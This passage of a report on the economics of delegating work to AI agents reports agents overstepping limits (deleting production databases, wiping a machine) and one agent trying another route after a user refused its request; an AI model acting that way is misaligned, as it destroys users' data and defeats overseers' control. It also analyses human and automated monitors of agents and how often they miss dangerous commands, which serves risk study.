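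Aviation has collected reports of near misses for decades. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA still warns users of its confidential aviation reporting system not to estimate total frequencies from it, even though the system combines multiple reports of the same event. Near-miss reports are good for finding hazards, but they depend on people noticing the events and choosing to report them.

### Stress tests

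A firm can create a dangerous situation in a sandbox instead of waiting for one to occur. To test for a repeat of the PocketOS case, it could give the agent credentials that don't work and leave a powerful token in an unrelated file. If the agent destroys the database in 2% of these tests, and one in 1,000 real tickets presents a similar situation, the severe-loss rate from this cause is 1 in 50,000 tickets. A thousand test runs would produce about 20 failures, enough for a fair estimate of the 2%.

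Tests need to be repeated because an agent may damage something on one attempt and not the next. If a task goes wrong 5% of the time, a single run will usually miss the problem, but 60 runs have about a 95% chance of revealing it. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) bases its test on repeated runs, restoring the database before each one and comparing the final state with the changes the task allowed. The test prices the damage in dollars where it can. If an agent makes a change without required approval, the test counts it as irreversible, because resetting the record can't supply the missing approval.

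Stress tests have produced dangerous behaviour. In *InfraBench* (2026), agents repaired and maintained computer infrastructure. A review of 515 runs flagged three destructive file operations, and in one case an agent wiped a machine to make it rejoin its group after a network fault. Three in 515 is about 1 in 170, or 58 times the firm's break-even rate. But according to the paper, its counts are not a calibrated risk rate. The faults are difficult by design, so to estimate its own risk, a firm would have to know how often its tickets resemble them.

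The main weakness is that a firm can test only the situations it thinks of. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. Every case involved an attacker's hidden instructions, so an agent could pass all of them and still do what the Replit agent did. Reports of past accidents can suggest tests to fill such gaps. The firm also has to repeat its tests after each model update and re-estimate how often the dangerous situations arise when it gives the agent new work.

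### Extrapolating from samples

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate the risk of behaviour that has not appeared in testing. A model's responses vary, so a prompt that produces a safe response in one trial may still have a small chance of producing a dangerous one. The researchers measured this chance for each prompt, either by calculating it from the model or by sampling many responses. They then looked at how the highest chances grew as they tested more prompts.

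If a prompt's chance of producing the behaviour is *p*, its score is:

score = −ln(−ln(*p*))

The score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores in their test and extended it. In an invented example, the riskiest prompt in 100 has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 1 million chance. The number of zeros falls by a quarter, from eight to six. The method would predict another drop of a quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, giving about 1 in 32,000 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 1 in 2,400 for the riskiest in 100,000.

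This method was tested on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Forecasts of the chance that at least one response out of many would be harmful were off by a factor of about 20 on average when 1,000 prompts were used. With an error that large, a firm could estimate a true rate of 1 in 50,000 as either 1 in 2,500 or 1 in a million. It would stop a profitable programme in the first case and take the risk far too lightly in the second.

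Applying the method to agents would take more work. Jones and colleagues tested single responses and multiple-choice questions, whereas an agent's run may involve dozens of steps. The firm would also have to repeat each ticket many times in a sandbox. At $2 a run, 100 attempts at each of 1,000 tickets would cost $200,000, only somewhat less than the $300,000 for 150,000 ordinary sandbox runs. And the 100 attempts would produce no failures on most tickets whose risk was far below 1 in 100.

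The forecasts also assume that the prompts in the test resemble those in later use. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the prompts differ, and they forecast at most a thousandfold increase in scale. A firm that tested its agent on disk-space tickets could not use the results for database migrations, and it would need to measure again after a model update.

Combining methods seems most promising. Stress tests can reveal specific dangers, planted commands can measure how well the controls work, and pooled records can show whether the resulting estimate is roughly right. If all three suggest a rate of around 1 in 50,000, the firm has a fairly good case that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000, which is what matters for the decision.

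### When the size of the loss is uncertain too

The running example assumes that every severe loss costs $500,000, but real losses vary enormously. A common model for this is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest severe loss is *m*, the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is:

(*m*/*x*)<sup>*α*</sup>

The number *α* is the tail index, and a lower value makes very large losses more common. The average loss is *αm*/(*α* − 1) if *α* is above 1. If *α* is 1 or less, the average is infinite. Here are the results when severe losses start at $10,000 and each successful run saves $50:

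| Tail index | Median loss | Average loss | Share of expected cost from the largest 1% of losses | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $14,100 | $20,000 | 10% | 1 in 400 |
| 1.2 | $17,800 | $60,000 | 46% | 1 in 1,200 |
| 1.05 | $19,400 | $210,000 | 80% | 1 in 4,200 |

The last two rows would look almost the same to a firm that had seen a few losses, because the medians are so close, but the average loss is three and a half times as large in the last row. Past losses also tend to understate the risk. With a tail index of 1.2, the average of ten losses would be below the true average of $60,000 more than 80% of the time, because the sample would usually not include any of the rare, very large losses.

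More data improves the estimate only slowly. Even with 100 recorded losses, an estimated tail index of 1.2 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.96 to 1.44. The average loss would be $33,000 at the top of that range and infinite at the bottom. The firm in the running example would need about 500 years to record that many losses.

A company that uses AI agents can't yet get good figures on losses from other users. Kumar and colleagues left financial losses out of their analysis because too few sources reported them. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with companies' disclosures to the US financial regulator. When a company had not disclosed a relevant risk, the comparison could not show whether the incident had cost nothing or the company had withheld the cost.

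Banks have better data, and it suggests very heavy tails. In 2004, Marco Moscadelli of the Bank of Italy analysed operational losses, such as those from errors, fraud and system failures, at 89 banks. For most of the banks' eight lines of business, the estimated tail index was below 1, which implies an infinite average loss. A bank's losses are finite in practice, but with tails this heavy, the average of past losses is a poor guide to future ones.

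The evidence on cyber losses is more mixed. Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette estimated in 2010 that the number of people affected by a data breach had a tail index of about 0.7. Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest found in 2016 that a lognormal distribution, which has a finite average but can produce very large values, fitted American breaches well. Both studies measured records rather than dollars, and the cost of a breach may not rise in proportion to its size.

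A firm that can't estimate the tail of its loss distribution can sometimes cap its losses, for example by limiting what an agent can access or spend. If no loss could exceed $1 million, the average loss would be about $40,000 with a tail index of 1.2 and $51,000 with an index of 1.05, so the firm would have little need to know which index was right.

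## When is a human check worth its cost?

A human check is worth its cost when it prevents a larger expected loss. In the running example, checking every ticket costs more than it saves, but checking the riskiest tenth is worthwhile if the reviewer catches more than about one dangerous action in ten. That is harder than it sounds, because people are poor at noticing rare errors. In one large test, they caught only 14% of dangerous commands. An automated check caught far more, but such checks may miss the same things as the agents they supervise.

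### The review rule

Let *c* be the cost of a check and *d* its catch rate, the share of severe losses it prevents. A check pays when:

*d* × *p* × *L* > *c*

In the running example, the expected loss is $10 per run. A $10 check that catches 80% of severe losses prevents $8 of that, and a $10 check that catches all of them would only break even. At the 80% rate, checking all 10,000 runs costs $100,000 and prevents $80,000 in expected losses, so the firm is $20,000 worse off.

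Suppose that 10% of the runs, such as those that change a production database, account for 95% of the expected loss. Checking only these runs costs $10,000 and prevents $76,000 in expected losses. Each of these runs has an expected loss of $95, compared with about 56 cents for each of the others, so a $10 check is worthwhile for a database change but not for a service restart. Selective checking also reduces CVaR95 from $687,000 to $480,000 a year.

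Checks can still save money if the firm picks out risky runs less accurately than this. Checking a tenth of the runs saves money as long as that tenth carries more than 12.5% of the risk, and a random tenth would carry 10% on average. But less accurate selection leaves more of the risk unchecked.

If the firm can't tell its tickets apart, the right policy depends on the overall rate of severe losses. With the same $10 check and accident-free staff, the best choices are:

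| Chance of a severe loss per run | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 40,000 | Let the agent act alone |
| Between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 2,500 | Check every run |
| Above 1 in 2,500 | Keep the tickets with staff |

A check can therefore partly make up for not knowing the rate. Suppose the firm knows only that the rate is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 5,000. In the worst case, delegation loses $50 per run without checks and gains $20 per run with them, but it gains that much only if the catch rate really is 80%.

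A firm with little capital should pay more for checks. With logarithmic utility, the firm with $600,000 in capital treats a severe loss as being as bad as about 21,500 lost savings, or $1.07 million. Checking every run is therefore worth about $17 per run to that firm, more than the $10 cost. But if it can identify the riskiest tenth of runs, checking any other run is worth only about $1, so it should still check only the riskiest tenth.

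### Choosing what to review

Xu and colleagues tested selective review on records of 1,000 runs by coding agents. Their method scores each action on how hard it would be to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, when it comes in the run, and how clearly the agent would be to blame. Irreversibility multiplies the other scores, so reading a file always scores zero. The method uses these scores to estimate the run's expected loss, and it asks for a review when the loss avoided would exceed the cost of reviewing. They compared this with two other policies:

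| Policy | Runs reviewed | CVaR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Review any run that deletes data, uses a database or moves money | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Follow the recommendations of a panel of AI models | 51.3% | about $3,100 |
| Review when the avoided loss exceeds the cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |

The cost-based method matched the AI panel's CVaR95 with just over a third as many reviews. In one worked example, an agent fixes a date-reading program, then changes a live database. Only two of its ten actions score above zero, and the database change scores nearly eight times as high as the code edit. A reviewer with little time could check only the database change.

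However, these losses were estimated by rules that assigned a dollar figure to each run, not observed, and the share of a loss that a review prevents was assumed. An expert audit accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which suggests that the rules are sensible but not that the dollar amounts are right. The same estimates were also used both to choose which runs the method would review and to measure the result, which gave the method an advantage over the AI panel.

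The risk score predicted ordinary task failure only modestly well. Given one failed run and one successful run, it rated the failed run as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiment supports reviewing selectively, but a firm may not be able to find 95% of its own risk in 10% of its runs.

### How well people catch rare errors

In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report occasional double jumps. They missed more of these after the first half hour. People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In the running example, a reviewer who checked only the riskiest tenth of tickets would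 see about one disastrous ticket in 5,000, or one every five years.

People also tend to rely too much on automated systems, a tendency called automation bias. In a 1999 flight simulation by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, some participants had a reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments. They missed events that the computer failed to report, and did worse at monitoring than participants without it.

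Recent data on AI agents is even less encouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

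The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no data of their own to lose, so engineers protecting their own database might do better. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was replacing these prompts with its own automated check. Still, only a very large correction would raise 14% to 80%.

People are better at catching problems when problems are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan (2026) had people outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying travel insurance, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed each action individually blocked 60% of these and about 6% of the actions the task required. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

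Another group in this experiment could set standing rules to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the out-of-bounds actions they were asked about. People who were asked about every action approved only 40% of the out-of-bounds ones. The comparison is imperfect, because the rules determined which prompts people saw. But the group with rules saw fewer prompts and was not more careful, so a firm can't assume that people will read prompts just because there are fewer of them.

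Reviewers may also become less careful over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by agents in 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Detailed comments fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of reviewers' reviews. Approvals of code written by people fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. However, the agents' code may have improved, in which case approving more of it was reasonable.

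Knowing about the risks of agents doesn't seem to make developers check agent actions much more carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of 203 surveyed developers often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. The figure was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, it was 61%.

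### Making checks easier to do well

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention. Many eventually turn the prompts off. Zhong and colleagues found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

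Showing people the effects of an action may help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands without looking closely. Those developers may just be more careful, but a list of the files a command would delete is easier to judge than the command itself.

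Refusing a request may not be enough to stop an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes a user who refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach. The user couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit they had tried to set. If an engineer refuses to let the agent delete a database volume, the firm should also block other ways of deleting it.

### What a low catch rate does to the example

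This is what happens to the value of a $10 check when the catch rate falls:

| Catch rate | Net result of checking every run | Net result of checking the riskiest 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −$20,000 | $66,000 |
| 50% | −$50,000 | $37,500 |
| 13.6% | −$86,400 | $2,920 |
| 5% | −$95,000 | −$5,250 |

Selective checking saves money if the catch rate is above about 10.5%, not counting false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly rejected 6% of the tickets checked, the firm would lose about $3,000 in savings, enough to cancel the gain from checking at a 13.6% catch rate.

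Overestimating the catch rate is most dangerous when the firm uses the estimate to justify using a riskier agent. Suppose the agent causes a severe loss once in 5,000 runs. With an 80% catch rate, delegating and checking every run gains the firm $200,000 a year on average. If the catch rate is only 13.6%, the firm loses an average of $464,000 a year, and it could easily go a year without finding out.

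The firm can measure the catch rate the same way it would test its other controls, by planting harmless imitations of dangerous tickets. Adding 50 imitations to the year's 1,000 checks would cost $500 in reviewers' time. Reviewers would also see dangerous-looking tickets more often, which might keep them alert. Airport security uses a similar method, inserting images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners see.

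Quick approvals can cost more than they save if an agent asks for them too often. At $100 an hour, an eight-second approval costs about 22 cents. If each run had one prompt, placed just before its most dangerous action, a 13.6% catch rate would prevent $1.36 of expected loss per run, so even a careless click would be worthwhile. But if the agent asked for approval 30 times in a run, the prompts would cost $6.67 and prevent at most about $1.36, because the other 29 would prevent almost no loss.

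### Will checking keep up with automation?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that it won't. They expect automation to keep getting cheaper as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while checking still depends on scarce human time. In their model, the cost of checking a task is:

reviewer's wage × time until the result is clear ÷ reviewer's experience

A firm uses an agent when the agent costs less than a person, and checks the work if it can afford to. As agents improve, more tasks become cheap to automate but too expensive to check. These tasks make up the "Runaway Risk Zone", where the model predicts that firms will deploy agents anyway.

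The economists also expect experienced reviewers to become scarcer. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing the routine tasks that agents take over. Experts' corrections can become training data that helps automate more of the experts' work. Checking becomes more expensive if the remaining experts' pay rises faster than their reviewing speed.

This is a theoretical model, and it doesn't measure how quickly either cost is changing. Growth in the number of tickets wouldn't by itself make checks unprofitable in the running example. If the firm delegated 100,000 tickets, checking the riskiest tenth at six minutes each would take 1,000 hours instead of 100, but would also prevent ten times as much loss. Checks would become unprofitable only if reviewers became much more expensive or less careful.

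Leaving work unchecked can be the right choice. The firm in the running example is right to leave 90% of its tickets unchecked. But it might misjudge the risk or ignore losses that fall on other people.

The argument is strongest for work whose faults take a long time to appear. An engineer can see immediately that a command would delete the customer database. The engineer will find it harder to tell whether anyone will need a directory of old files, and may learn the answer only when an auditor asks for them three years later.

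### Automated checks and shared blind spots

Some of the checking can be automated. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline during long sessions. If such a check cost 10 cents per run, the firm could check every ticket for $1,000 a year and prevent $89,000 of expected loss.

A human check would then be worth much less. The remaining expected loss would be $11,000 a year, so an engineer with an 80% catch rate who reviewed the riskiest tenth would prevent about $8,400 of it, at a cost of $10,000. The $8,400 estimate may be too high, because the firm would most need people to catch what the automated check missed. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught about 15% of the commands that the automated check blocked, but only six of the 116 that it missed, or about 5%.

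Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence. Models with similar training may make the same mistakes, so the checker may approve an action for the same reason the agent chose it. Anthropic tested its check on clearly dangerous commands, but an agent's own mistakes may look sensible to a similar model. If the check caught 89% of planted commands but only 40% of the agent's real mistakes, the remaining expected loss would be $60,000 a year, more than five times the firm's estimate. Human review of the riskiest tenth would then be well worth its cost again if the reviewer caught 80%.

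Outside testing can reduce this problem. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, looked for attacks that got past Anthropic's check. After Anthropic improved the check, it caught about half of the previously missed attacks in a set Anthropic had never seen. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These were deliberate attacks, so the results don't show how often the check misses an honest mistake. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

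Even when an automated check correctly flags an action, the person who reviews it may approve it anyway. In Ting Yan's experiment, a model that screened actions for another group referred all seven out-of-bounds actions to people, who approved 46% of them. The firm may do better to block the most dangerous actions outright and have an engineer carry them out separately.

### When to take control back

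A firm can also wait for signs of trouble before stepping in. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, study incidents that make further incidents more likely. In one session they examined, a coding agent tried to read a script from the wrong location, then wrongly reported that part of the software's set-up was missing. If an error like this stays in the agent's working record, the agent may base its next decision on it.

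They represent this with a Hawkes process, a standard model of events that cluster:

current incident rate = baseline rate + the remaining effect of each earlier incident

For example, suppose the baseline rate is one error an hour and each error raises the rate by two an hour, an increase that halves every ten minutes. Right after an isolated error, the rate is three an hour. If no other error occurs, it falls to 1.5 an hour after 20 minutes.

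Yan and colleagues tested whether knowing about earlier incidents improved predictions in two data sets. AgentLogs contains records of coding agents on GitHub, and the researchers tested their predictions on 78 sessions with 52 incidents. They also used 9,017 decisions, with 270 failures, from ODCV-Bench, a set of tasks in which agents face competing goals and constraints.

Log-likelihood rises when a model gives a higher probability to what actually happened. On AgentLogs, incident history improved the log-likelihood of timing predictions by 10.0 units (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6), roughly equivalent to giving each of the 52 incidents a 21% higher probability. On ODCV-Bench, the gain was 4.2 units per 1,000 decisions (interval 1.9 to 7.0), or roughly a 15% higher probability for each failure.

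These gains are modest, and the analysis was exploratory. The incident labels for AgentLogs were provisional, and the researchers had tried other versions of their model before settling on the test. The incidents were mostly ordinary errors, so the data doesn't show that severe losses cluster. It also doesn't show that one error causes the next, since some sessions may simply be harder. If an early error misled the agent, correcting it or starting a new session may be enough, but the firm should probably give an unusually hard ticket to an engineer.

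Taking control also has a cost, because the engineer has to find out what the agent has done. Suppose each handover costs $10 and letting the agent finish would save $50. Ignoring any later handovers, the engineer should take over when the expected loss from letting the agent continue exceeds $60, a severe-loss risk above 1 in 8,300. The engineer should hand the ticket back only when the expected loss falls below $40, a risk below 1 in 12,500. Between those points, whoever has the ticket should keep it, because the firm could otherwise waste money passing it back and forth.

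Yan and colleagues used a simulation to train a system that decides when to switch control and how much to check. The system scored better than leaving either the AI or the human in charge throughout. When the simulation started under AI control, people were in charge 46% of the time at the standard level of clustering. Halving the strength of clustering cut that share to 1%, and raising the strength by half increased the share to 74%. Higher switching costs made the system more likely to stay with whoever started in control.

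The evidence that taking control helps comes only from this simulation, which assumes that supervisors notice incidents promptly and that checking makes further incidents less likely. Research on approval fatigue makes it doubtful that people notice incidents promptly, though software can count failed commands reliably. Claude Code already has a simple rule of this kind. When its automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval.

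Waiting for warning signs doesn't help if the first serious mistake causes the disaster. Nobody could have taken over in time once the PocketOS agent had sent its deletion command. But a rule that paused the agent when it ran into a credentials problem earlier could have prevented the loss.

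## Who pays for the loss, and how does that shift the line?

The break-even rates so far assume that whoever decides to delegate gets all the savings and pays for all the losses. In practice, an engineer who skips a check saves their own time but risks the firm's money, and a firm with few assets risks its customers' money. People who pay for only a small part of a loss have reason to accept a more dangerous agent than if they paid for all of it. Agent suppliers' contracts leave almost all of the loss with the firm using the agent, which usually has to answer to its own customers as well.

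### The employee's break-even rate

Suppose an engineer gives a ticket to the agent and keeps the whole $50 saving, for example by finishing work earlier. If the agent wipes the database, the engineer loses $5,000, perhaps through a missed bonus. The engineer's break-even rate is $50 ÷ $5,000, or 1 in 100, but it would be 1 in 10,000 if the engineer had to pay for the whole $500,000 loss. If the agent causes a severe loss once in 1,000 runs, the engineer gains an average of $45 per run and the firm loses an average of $495.

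The same problem affects checks. A reviewer with an 80% catch rate prevents $76 of expected loss on each of the firm's riskiest tickets, at a cost of $10. If the reviewer bears 1% of the loss, that check is worth only 76 cents to them. People approve dangerous commands partly because of fatigue, but even an alert reviewer may have little to gain from reading carefully.

Incentives can also make staff too cautious. If the firm fills the engineer's saved time with more tickets, the engineer might save only 10 cents' worth of effort per run and still face the $5,000 penalty. The engineer would reject any agent that causes a severe loss more than once in 50,000 runs, although the firm could profit from one that does so five times as often.

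In principle, the firm could fix both problems by giving the engineer the same share of savings and losses. With 1% of each, the engineer gains 50 cents per run and risks $5,000, so the break-even rate is 1 in 10,000. But the firm may not be able to see how much effort the engineer saved, and few employees would accept a contract with a $5,000 penalty for an accident.

### When a better model makes the firm worse off

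Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task by hand. The chance that a delegated task succeeds is:

AI's success rate + AI's failure rate × share of errors caught × worker's success rate

The worker weighs the benefit of success against the loss from failure and the effort required. The institution that employs the worker has its own benefit and loss, and takes only part of the worker's effort into account. It can't choose how the worker does the task.

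In the paper's default case, the worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. The institution gains 14 or loses 12, and it counts 30% of the worker's effort. The worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand, and the AI succeeds 65% of the time at no cost. The effort of working by hand depends on the worker's efficiency and is 1.25 for a fairly efficient worker, so working by hand is worth 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 1.25 = 3.25 to that worker.

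Now suppose this worker is poor at checking and would catch only 23% of the AI's errors even with full effort. Checking is then never worth the trouble, and the worker compares working by hand with delegating unchecked:

| AI's success rate | Worker's payoff by hand | Worker's payoff from unchecked delegation | Worker's choice | Institution's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 3.25 | 3.10 | By hand | 7.13 |
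| 70% | 3.25 | 3.80 | Delegate | 6.20 |
| 75% | 3.25 | 4.50 | Delegate | 7.50 |

When the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, the worker starts delegating and the institution's payoff falls from 7.13 to 6.20. The AI still fails more often than the worker, but the worker no longer has to do the task. The worker delegates once the AI's success rate reaches 66.1%, but the institution gains only once it reaches 73.6%. Between those two rates, delegation leaves the institution worse off than manual work would.

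The worker switches all at once because each delegated task changes their payoff by the same amount, so if one task is worth delegating, all of them are. A small improvement in the worker's checking can cause a similar jump. With the AI at 65%, a slightly better checker would go from doing everything by hand to delegating everything and catching about 22% of the AI's errors. The institution's payoff would fall from 7.13 to about 6.18. The institution would gain from the AI only if the worker caught at least about 37% of the errors.

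Huang and colleagues chose the default numbers to make these effects visible, so they don't show how common the effects are. The researchers also applied the model to records of a clinician reading chest X-rays. With AI help, the clinician took about a third less time but got 39.5% of cases fully right, compared with 44.7% alone, a difference of only two cases out of 38. The researchers present this as a way to link data to the model and don't claim that it confirms the model.

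The model also assumes every failure costs the same, so it leaves out rare, severe losses. Adding them could make the problem worse. In the model's default case, the institution has about twice as much at stake in each task as the worker, whereas the firm in the first example loses 100 times as much as its engineer.

A bonus for success may not help. In the 70% case, if the institution gave the worker 1 unit of its benefit from each success, the worker would still delegate, and the institution's payoff would fall further, to 5.50. Rewarding the worker for checking, with a reward worth a fifth of the effort, would raise the institution's payoff only from 6.20 to about 6.28, because this worker catches so few errors. Blocking the AI for this task would raise it to 7.13, if the institution could enforce the block. This is a good reason for a firm to set the delegation line through permissions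 instead of leaving each engineer to choose.

### Owners with little to lose

A firm's owners can have the same problem as its employees. Under limited liability, owners can lose what they put into a company, but its creditors usually can't take their other wealth. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) works out how this affects the risks people take. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can pay only $30,000, so they treat the accident as a $30,000 one.

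In one scenario, the firm's severe losses fall on its customers, who can sue for the full $500,000, but the owners take out the savings as they arrive and leave only $100,000 in the company. Because the owners can lose only that $100,000, their break-even rate is $50 ÷ $100,000, or 1 in 2,000, which is five times the right rate when all losses count. If the agent causes a severe loss once in 5,000 runs, the owners gain an average of $30 per run, while their customers lose an average of $80.

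Shavell separates two effects. People with few assets take part in risky activities too often, and they take too little care when they do. The second effect depends on how well care works. Checking the riskiest tenth of tickets costs $10,000. At an 80% catch rate, the check prevents $76,000 in losses and saves the owners a fifth of that, $15,200, so they still pay for it. At a 30% catch rate, it prevents $28,500 but saves the owners only $5,700, so they skip it even though it is worth nearly three times its cost.

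The firm with $600,000 was more cautious because it could pay for the loss but would have very little left. A firm with $100,000 can't pay in full, so a $500,000 accident costs its owners no more than a $100,000 one. The owners' caution also depends on their other wealth. An owner with $1 million elsewhere and $100,000 in the company would accept a risk of about 1 in 2,100, even with logarithmic utility. An owner who has put everything into the company could be far more careful.

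Owners of a profitable company also lose its future profits if it fails. If they value those at $400,000, they have $500,000 at stake, and their break-even rate returns to 1 in 10,000. The problem is therefore probably worst when a company has little money and its owners don't expect it to last, or when they can easily start again under another name.

### What the vendor pays

A company that loses data, as PocketOS did, might hope to recover the cost from its suppliers (in that case Anthropic, Cursor and Railway), but vendors' standard contracts make this difficult.

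Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to its business customers, limit its liability to the fees a customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude liability for lost profits and lost data. Anthropic promises to defend customers against claims by outsiders and pay any resulting judgment, but only if the claim concerns intellectual property. The customer has to decide where human review is appropriate.

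If the firm in the running example spent $2 on each run, it would pay $20,000 in fees a year. Even without the exclusion for lost data, recovering that amount would cover only 4% of a severe loss. With the exclusion, the firm should expect to recover nothing for a wiped database. For beta services, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit liability to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less, and provide no indemnity.

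OpenAI set a similar limit of 12 months' payments in the May 2025 version of its business agreement, with exceptions for gross negligence, willful misconduct and its indemnities. A customer who could prove gross negligence might therefore recover more, but an ordinary mistake by an agent would probably not qualify. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, make users responsible for what agents do on their behalf, including any payments, and for providing oversight suited to the possible consequences.

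When an employee uses a personal account at work, a different contract may apply. Under Anthropic's separate terms for individual plans, which also cover its coding agent, users are responsible for all activity on their accounts. The firm could then have an accident on its own systems without being a party to the contract with the vendor.

These are standard terms, and a large customer may be able to negotiate better ones. Vendors also want to protect their reputations, which gives them a reason to make agents safer even when they don't pay for accidents. But a loss that never becomes public is unlikely to hurt a vendor's reputation much.

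Here is one way the savings and losses might be divided if the vendor paid nothing:

| Party | Gain per run | Share of a severe loss | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | $5 | $5,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Firm's owners | $40 | $100,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Customers | $5 | $395,000 | 1 in 79,000 |
| Everyone together | $50 | $500,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The customers gain $5 through lower prices but bear most of the loss, so they need a much safer agent than the other two do. They also have no say in what the agent is allowed to do, and may not know that the firm uses one.

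### What courts and the new EU rules change

A firm can't avoid responsibility by blaming its AI system. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a customer asked the airline's chatbot about discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly replied that the customer could apply for the discount after buying a ticket. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

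The case concerned bad advice from a chatbot and a very small sum, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. But its reasoning fits the wider legal position that AI agents are tools, and that their actions are attributed to the people or companies that use them. Li describes this position as not in serious dispute.

Vendors may be liable too. Li cites a case against Workday, whose software screens job applicants. In July 2024, a California court allowed a discrimination claim to proceed on the basis that both Workday and the employers using its software could be directly liable. The court did not find that Workday had done anything wrong, but its decision suggests that a contract between a vendor and a firm may not protect the vendor from claims by outsiders, who never agreed to it.

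The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further for some victims. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, so the victim doesn't have to show carelessness. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer can't use a contract to remove an injured person's right to compensation. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products put on the market after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 rules.

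The directive would do little for the firm in the running example. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, and it excludes data used for professional purposes. A company whose production database was wiped would have to rely on its contract or on other national law. Someone who lost family photos because of a defective agent might have a claim. They would have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the loss, although a court can presume either in some technically complex cases. A firm that builds an agent into its own product could itself count as the manufacturer.

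It may also be hard to say what makes an agent defective. In the PocketOS case, a court could blame the agent for using the token, the host for issuing it, or the customer for leaving it in a file. The Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Four ways to make the decision maker pay

Strict liability makes a firm pay whenever its agent causes harm. It works well for a firm that can afford the loss, because the firm has the right incentives to limit its use of the agent and to take care. The strongest objection is that it can't make a firm pay money it doesn't have. Owners with $100,000 at stake would still accept a 1 in 2,000 chance of a severe loss, and their customers would recover at most a fifth of that loss.

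Negligence, the main alternative to strict liability, makes a firm pay only if it took too little care. Shavell finds that this can give a firm with few assets a stronger reason to be careful. Under strict liability, the owners skip the reviewer who catches 30% of severe losses, because the check costs $10,000 and saves them only $5,700. Under negligence, if a court would treat the check as sufficient care, it removes their whole expected liability of about $20,000 and is worth buying. But customers would then bear the remaining $71,500 of expected losses, and the owners would have no reason to consider those losses when deciding how much to delegate.

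Shavell assumed that care takes effort but doesn't cost money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later paper, shows that when care costs money, strict liability can produce more care than a negligence rule. A firm has to pay its reviewers, so it isn't clear which rule would make the firm more careful.

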